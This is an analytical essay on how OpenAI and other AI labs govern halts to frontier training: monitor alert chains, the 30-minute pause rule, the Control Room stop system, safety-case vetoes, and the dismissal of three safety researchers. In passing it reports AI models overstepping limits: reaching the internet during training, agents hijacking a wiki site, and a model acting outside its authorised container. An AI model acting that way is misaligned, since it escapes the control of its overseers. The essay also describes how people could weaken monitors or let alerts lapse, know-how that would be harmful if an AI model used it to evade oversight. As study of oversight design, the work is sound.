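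OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

Fortune reports that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. That commitment is good evidence that OpenAI didn't stage the pause to win credit for caution, because the company didn't invent the trigger at the time. The evidence isn't conclusive, since OpenAI wrote the threshold and also judged whether Astra had met it.

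The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI used the time to find the cause of a new incident and add two independent layers of protection.

OpenAI has described the cost of the pauses only in general terms. It wrote of "great cost and delays" in August, and later of a competitive disadvantage from pausing training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At the Llama prices used earlier, leaving 16,000 GPUs idle for the eleven days of the second pause would cost about $38 million. OpenAI may well have had more GPUs than that, but it could also have used some of them for other work.

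Monitoring costs money even when nothing is paused. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing as the model activity they watch. If the monitored activity took up half of a cluster, monitoring it would use the equivalent of a tenth of the cluster. Over 140 days, that would equal the computing lost in a two-week pause of the whole cluster.

### The 30-minute rule

The August post describes a chain of automated monitors. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity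 unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity.

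OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training, so it requires a pause when the evidence is evenly balanced. Australia's 2005 Act put the burden on the workers who had stopped work.

Suppose the monitors send 100 highest-priority alerts in a year and 3 of them are real. Within 30 minutes the teams prove 60 false, but they can't settle the other 40, which include the 3 real ones. They therefore pause 40 times, 37 of them mistakenly. If each pause idles the Llama machines for five hours, including the restart, the 40 pauses cost about $29 million. The pauses are worthwhile if each real hazard would have cost the company more than about $9.5 million.

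The default should also make pausing much easier for the person who does it. An engineer who halts a run on her own judgement has to claim that there is a danger, and she looks foolish if there isn't. Under the 30-minute rule, she only has to say that nobody could rule out a danger, and a colleague who lets the run continue has to explain why.

The formula that includes a cost of silence shows how much this could matter. Suppose the engineer gets no reward for being right (G = 0) and, without the rule, a mistaken pause and a missed hazard would each do $10,000 of damage to her career. She would pause only if the chance of a real hazard was above 50%. If the rule cuts the damage from a mistaken pause to $1,000 and raises the damage from a missed hazard to $49,000, her threshold falls to 2%.

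This assumes managers enforce the rule. The August post contains no promise of immunity for people who pause and no penalty for people who fail to. It also leaves open what counts as conclusive, who decides if the security team is satisfied and the safety team is not, and who may restart the activity. A research manager with a deadline could argue over each of these.

This rule makes bad-faith pauses harder because the monitors raise the alert, so nobody can invent one. Someone on the research team who wanted to stop a rival's run could still work slowly and let the 30 minutes expire, but either of the other two teams could find the proof needed to clear the alert. It seems more likely that someone would clear a real alert to keep a run on schedule. A record of what each team checked would help expose both kinds of abuse.

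### The delay on 20 September

A month after OpenAI published the 30-minute rule, monitors took no more than 15 minutes to detect the behaviour that led to the second pause, and someone began checking three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, staff did not stop the job until two and a half hours after that. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) also describes an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. If the alert was highest-priority, the teams should have paused the job about two hours earlier under the rule.

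The press accounts don't show how much of the two-and-a-half-hour delay was spent deciding to pause and how much was spent shutting the job down. The decision may have been slow. When three teams share a duty to pause, each may wait for another to act, and the person checking the alert may keep hoping to prove it false. Or the teams may have decided quickly and then struggled to stop the job.

In November OpenAI turned mainly to the equipment, announcing Control Room, its 35-second stop system. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a job needs permission each time it asks a model for output. Once someone marks the job as stopped, the system refuses its next request. The stop takes 35 seconds because machines keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until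 it is working again.

Before Control Room, stopping a job could depend on whether the researcher who wrote its program had included a way to stop it. Control Room removes that dependence, which makes it harder for a team to resist a halt by claiming that its job can't be stopped safely or quickly. But 35 seconds is less than half a percent of the time that staff took in September, so if they spent most of that time deciding, a faster switch alone would have saved little time. Naming one person on each shift who must decide within 30 minutes would address slow decisions more directly.

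A fast stop also makes it safer to wait for evidence. If shutting down a job takes 35 seconds, the teams can use nearly all of the 30 minutes to check whether the alert is a false alarm. With an hour-long shutdown, a cautious engineer would have to start before anyone had checked the alert properly. A fast stop helps in this way only with hazards that develop slowly enough to allow half an hour of checking.

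When monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, OpenAI's system now calls security staff and stops the job without waiting for human approval, according to 日本時事新聞. Reviewers can verify the internet access from network records, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions first.

### Vetoes and dissenting reports

The September guidelines concern the decision to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers require structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI and calls them an "aspirational north star."

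*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the steps of the review. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's alignment, the barriers around it and the monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, pointing out flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Finally, several senior leaders review the case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

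Someone who volunteers an objection to a rival team's run may be suspected of holding a grudge, but a colleague assigned to write the dissenting report is less open to that suspicion because finding faults is their job. The report also gives later reviewers a record of what the company knew before the run. An engineer's decision to halt the run in its second week over a hazard that the report raised will be hard to dismiss as a pretext if the team never answered the concern, but will look more like a nuisance halt if the team answered it fully.

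But an assigned critic can become a formality. A critic who needs the training team's goodwill for the next project may learn to raise objections that the team can easily answer. The company could rotate the job and check whether any dissenting report has ever changed a training run.

Giving each leader a separate veto stops more dangerous runs than a vote would, but also more safe ones. Suppose three leaders judge independently, and each would veto 60% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. At least one of them would veto about 94% of the dangerous runs and 14% of the safe ones. If stopping a run took two votes, they would stop about 65% of the dangerous runs and less than 1% of the safe ones.

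The reviewers are unlikely to be independent of one another, though. They work for the same chief executive, probably hold shares in the company and face the same competitors. If all three give way to the same pressure, three vetoes work little better than one. The head of research may also be responsible for the run under review, which would be a further conflict of interest.

Capture can also happen through appointments, before anyone votes. A chief executive who knows that the head of safety can stop a training run may appoint someone unlikely to stop one. A cautious expert who has to persuade others might protect the company better than a compliant one with a veto. An independent committee could reduce this risk by approving the appointment and removal of anyone with a veto.

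Three named executives with a veto are easier to hold to account than thousands of employees with a right to halt training, because everyone involved knows who used the veto and the board can demand reasons. An executive could still use a veto as leverage, for instance by blocking a run until their own project gets more machines. The safety case and dissenting report would help expose this, because a veto based on something in neither document needs an explanation. There may be a good explanation, such as a newly discovered fault.

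The guidelines also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count both in their performance reviews. This gives research leaders a personal reason to take warnings seriously. However, marking them down for every incident or every pause would give them a motive to classify incidents as minor or to discourage pauses. Judging how well they responded would avoid both problems, but the quality of a response is harder to measure.

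Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases are reliable enough for this role. Westover mainly criticises a proposed system in which outside auditors could make a company halt, but most of the argument also applies to OpenAI's internal review. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore make judgements without a principled basis, under strong pressure to let work continue, and the company would go on taking risks with their approval. Westover also warns of favouritism between companies and of pauses that last too long.

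If Westover is right, vetoes are especially hard to review for bad faith. Nobody can show that an executive was wrong to block a run because the safety case was "not convincing", or wrong to let a dangerous run through. Westover would prefer cruder limits that leave less room for judgement, such as barring developers from using models less than six months old for AI research. Nobody could invoke such a limit selectively to hurt a rival team, but it would stop a lot of safe work.

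OpenAI's approach is more useful if reviewers treat a safety case as a list of specific claims to check, such as "the test machines have no internet access", rather than broad ones like "the model is aligned". The guidelines partly work this way, since a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

### Automatic pauses and false alarms

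Under the September guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This protects against an engineer being asleep or a manager ignoring the alert for convenience. Similarly, a pull on Toyota's line-stop cord stops the line if nobody responds.

The automatic pause might not have helped on 20 September, because someone began checking that alert within three minutes. If opening an alert counts as acknowledging it, one click would turn off the pause, and the run could continue while staff argued. The 30-minute rule is stronger in this respect because it requires an answer, but it relies on people to pause the run. A developer could combine the two by having the system pause the run after 30 minutes unless someone had recorded proof that the alert was false.

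An automated system doesn't pause a run to advance a career or hurt a rival, so its good faith isn't in question, but people can still exploit it. An on-call engineer who wants a run to stop could ignore the alert until the time to respond expires, then claim to have been asleep. This leaves less evidence than ordering a halt, but the company could look for such abuse by comparing how quickly each engineer answers alerts about different projects.

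Managers have an easier way to misuse the system, because they can make the monitors less sensitive. The alerts would then stop, and nobody would have to overrule an employee or cancel a pause. The company should therefore record every change to the monitors' settings and require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule.

Most alerts from automatic monitors can be false because the monitors check so many actions. Suppose that models take 10 million actions a day, and each of three layers of monitoring passes on 1% of what reaches it. Ten alerts a day would reach the staff, and if one was real, nine would be false. Checking each alert for 30 minutes would occupy three teams for five hours a day, and the studies of hospital alarms suggest that the teams would soon respond more slowly.

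Neither the August post nor press accounts of the later rules give a false-alarm rate for OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current internal activity. Such audits could produce a false-alarm rate, which outsiders need to judge how often the 30-minute rule leads to unneeded pauses and whether staff have reason to take alerts seriously.

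Outside assessors may be able to help. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in November. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. OpenAI chose the assessors, but before any particular halt was in dispute. However, they assess the systems, not the conduct of employees who pause a run.

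### What is in force and who may use it

OpenAI's rules differ in how far they have been put into practice. The August post describes the 30-minute rule as part of the company's "current implementation". The September guidelines are mostly recommendations for developers, although IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun following them. The November rules describe systems already running.

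| Rule | Published | Status when published |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pause unless they prove an alert false within 30 minutes | August | In force, as an expectation |
| Each senior reviewer can veto a run | September | Recommended, introduction under way |
| A colleague writes a dissenting report | September | Recommended, introduction under way |
| Unacknowledged high-priority alerts pause the run | September | Recommended, introduction under way |
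| Safety counts in leaders' performance reviews | September | Recommended, introduction under way |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | November | In force for all frontier research jobs |
| Internet access during training stops the job | November | In force |

OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

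None of the published rules gives ordinary staff a general right to halt work. The teams that receive alerts are expected to pause work, but only in response to an alert from a monitor. An engineer who notices a hazard that the monitors missed would have to persuade one of those teams or a senior leader to pause.

Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the disclosure process in September along with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour. Under the September guidelines, employees can also ask for the original records and samples of the model's output during an investigation. Access to the records would help an engineer defend a halt.

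The guidelines call for experiments to find the cause of a serious incident, regular updates to staff and a public account at the end. These investigations examine the model and the company's procedures. The published rules don't provide for a separate review of whether a person who paused a run, vetoed one or cleared an alert acted honestly. They also don't define abuse or offer immunity to people who act in good faith, so OpenAI would have to rely on its general employment policies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of whom had co-led the safety cases programme. The dismissals gave employees reason to wonder how those policies would work.

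### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers' published policies focus on when the company should stop and which senior body decides. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The three developers also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

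Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. It weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A firm commitment protects employees who call for a pause, because they can point to the company's own rule. Weaker language leaves more to managers' judgement, so employees have to argue that a pause is wise and may seem to oppose the company's plans.

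*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares who made the decisions at each company in 2025. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an alert threshold triggered a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

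In that comparison, neither Anthropic's arrangement nor Google DeepMind's names a person who can stop a run immediately, sets a time limit for answering an alert, or provides for a review of whoever called the pause. Both companies may have internal procedures that cover these points. Councils and boards are less likely than a single executive to act on one person's grudge, but they take time to meet, and a training run continues until they do.

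## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what its staff may tell outsiders. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said that any of the three halted a training run or tried to. But a developer that gives staff the right to halt runs would face similar disputes, because anyone who halts a run learns something that reporters, regulators and competitors would like to know, and some of those people will talk about it.

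### The allegation and the reply

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI did not name the organisation or describe the information. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

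On 8 October Korbak and colleagues published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to limit such designs. They also wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders.

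Their accounts describe three different situations. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he consulted board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to end the access, but it failed to do so, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

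OpenAI responded on 9 October with an internal memo and a public post. In the post, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

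Wang acknowledges opening the email, and the other two acknowledge working closely with outsiders. Much of the dispute is about whether the rules allowed this. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that staff were still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation during it. OpenAI could help settle that point by publishing the rules in force at the time, which should not reveal any secrets.

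### The Signal chats and the letter from Congress

Further details emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

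Disappearing messages are fairly weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for privacy. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee leaked, and that 80% of leakers and 40% of innocent employees in such a job would use disappearing messages. Finding them raises the chance of a leak from 20% to only about 33%. OpenAI still has a reasonable complaint if staff used such messages for work, since nobody can check what they shared. The researchers can't use the missing messages to clear themselves either.

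On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions and does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

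### How a leak can undo protection for a halt

The record of a halt includes a time, a model, a suspected danger and eventually a decision about whether to resume, which is enough for a reporter to write a story. If an engineer stopped a company's newest model because it seemed to be escaping, that would be news even if a colleague found an innocent explanation two hours later.

If the company then dismisses the person who leaked the record, colleagues may think it is punishing the halt. Before anyone had publicly established what the researchers had shared, Casar said OpenAI's dismissals looked like the firing of whistleblowers. People already had reasons for suspicion, because in 2024 OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of a safety team and an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including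 Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the researchers had leaked.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. That case concerned alleged discrimination, not a leak. OpenAI's stated reasons could be true in all of these cases, but employees who can't check them have to guess whether they are.

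Those guesses can stop people from halting work. Suppose ten engineers order halts in a year, and the company dismisses two of them for leaks and doesn't penalize the others. Colleagues who know only who halted and who left may think that a halt carries a 20% chance of dismissal. If losing the job would cost an engineer $200,000, the expected loss from a halt is $40,000, whether or not the hazard is real. An engineer who would receive $50,000 for being right would then halt only if the chance of a real hazard was above 80%.

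A person who halts work and also discloses it can lose protection for both. If an engineer halts a run and sends the log to a friend at a safety organisation that evening, the company can dismiss her for sending the log, even if it promised immunity for the halt. Managers may also treat the disclosure as evidence that she staged the halt for publicity, and she would then lose the immunity. While investigating the leak, they may read private messages in which she complains about the project's leader and use those against her.

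The law may not protect her either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but generally not those who go to the press or private organisations.

### Keeping the halt and the disclosure apart

A developer could start by investigating the halt and the disclosure separately. One group would review the halt using the logs and the engineer's stated reasons. Another would investigate the leak using messages and access records, and would not be allowed to count the halt against her. OpenAI's public statements give one explanation for all three dismissals, although the researchers' accounts involve an audit, an industry agreement and an email inbox. Separate findings on each researcher would have made it easier to tell whether all three had done something equally serious.

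The objection to separate investigations is that the same evidence can matter to both. If the engineer had told her friend in advance that she would stop the run at noon so that a newspaper could report it, that message would be the best evidence of a staged halt. The leak investigators should be able to pass on the message, but not the other contents of her phone. Two investigations may also take longer, and a company can't let a suspected leaker keep access to its secrets in the meantime. It could suspend her access immediately and keep paying her until both are finished.

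Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He and his colleagues wrote to the oversight bodies only afterwards. A developer could instead require someone outside the management line, such as a board committee or an outside arbitrator, to approve any dismissal for a leak. But outsiders may struggle to judge how much damage a technical disclosure could do, and briefing them means sharing the secret with more people.

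If this extra approval applied only to people who had halted work, it would also create a new reason for bad-faith halts. An employee who expected to be dismissed for a leak could order a halt to gain the extra protection. Requiring the approval for every dismissal over a leak would remove that incentive.

Publishing the reasons for a dismissal would help colleagues understand what they may safely do. "Breach of trust" could describe a careless email or the sale of designs to a competitor. Companies have good reasons to be brief, including the employee's privacy, the risk of a defamation claim and the danger of confirming that leaked information is genuine. They could still publish which rule the person broke, the general type of information involved and the kind of recipient.

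The employee should get fuller reasons in writing, since they usually know the information already. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised this with them. If OpenAI had raised it before deciding to dismiss them, they could have responded.

Staff could take a concern to an approved outside recipient if managers dismissed it. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. That is reasonable, because otherwise any employee could decide which outsiders receive a company's secrets. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the recipient in advance and specifying what staff may send and how. The three researchers asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three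 Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also treats this as the central issue.

Inviting an organisation in does not settle what employees may tell it. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, but its staff still ended up in a dispute over contacts with both. An approved recipient also gives spies another target, and a company may choose one that is unlikely to criticise it. Even a critical recipient may hold back if it depends on the company for access. Staff would therefore still need the option of going to a government agency.

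Finally, the company could tell all its staff about each halt within about an hour, without naming the person who ordered it. A leak would then add little to what thousands of people already knew, and employees would have less reason to suspect a cover-up. However, telling more people would make a leak more likely. If each person who knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak is 0.2% when 20 people know and about 39% when 5,000 do. The company should therefore write each notice on the assumption that a newspaper will print it.

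A notice to all staff might also help someone who halts work for publicity. Publishing the total number of halts every three months would reduce that benefit, because one halt among 80 is much less newsworthy than the only halt anyone has heard of.

### Which parts of a halt record should stay secret

OpenAI had serious reasons to worry about security. The dismissals followed the arrest of another employee, an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The full record of a halt could be valuable to a spy, since it might describe an unreleased model's design or an unfixed weakness that let a model escape from a test environment.

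But companies can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and did not disclose it until independent researchers did. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. According to Rep. Casar's office, he complained in September that Anthropic had not told Congress how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container. Disclosing that number would embarrass Anthropic if it were high, but it would not help anyone steal a model.

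A developer could therefore keep the technical file secret but publish the date of the halt, the general type of system and hazard, and whether work had resumed. If even that would expose a weakness, the developer could delay publication for 90 days, and someone outside management would have to approve any extension.

Even basic information about a halt, such as whether it is still in effect, can be useful to outsiders. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until there was independent oversight. OpenAI later said that its September pause had ended on 1 October. If the lawmakers meant that pause, it had been over for four weeks when they wrote.

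### Have staff become more reluctant to speak?

The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They probably still know many people at OpenAI, so their impression is some evidence, but they were defending themselves in a public dispute. Forlini reports continued discussion and controversy inside the company, which suggests that some employees are still speaking. None of these accounts compares how often staff raised concerns before and after the dismissals.

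Other statements were predictions, such as Wang's warning that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of the four organisations that began assessing its systems in November. These organisations may still have less access than the researchers wanted.

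Some of the reluctance to speak may also predate the dismissals. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees behind the 2024 open letter, had described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. Employees may also keep quiet because they expect managers to ignore them, as OpenAI executives reportedly did when staff warned about weak oversight of model testing months before the Hugging Face break-in.

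OpenAI could look for a change by comparing how many named and anonymous concerns staff raised before and after October. A shift towards anonymous reports would suggest that staff were more afraid to speak openly, even if the total stayed the same. A fall in conversations with outside organisations would be harder to interpret, because staff might be following the confidentiality rules more carefully.
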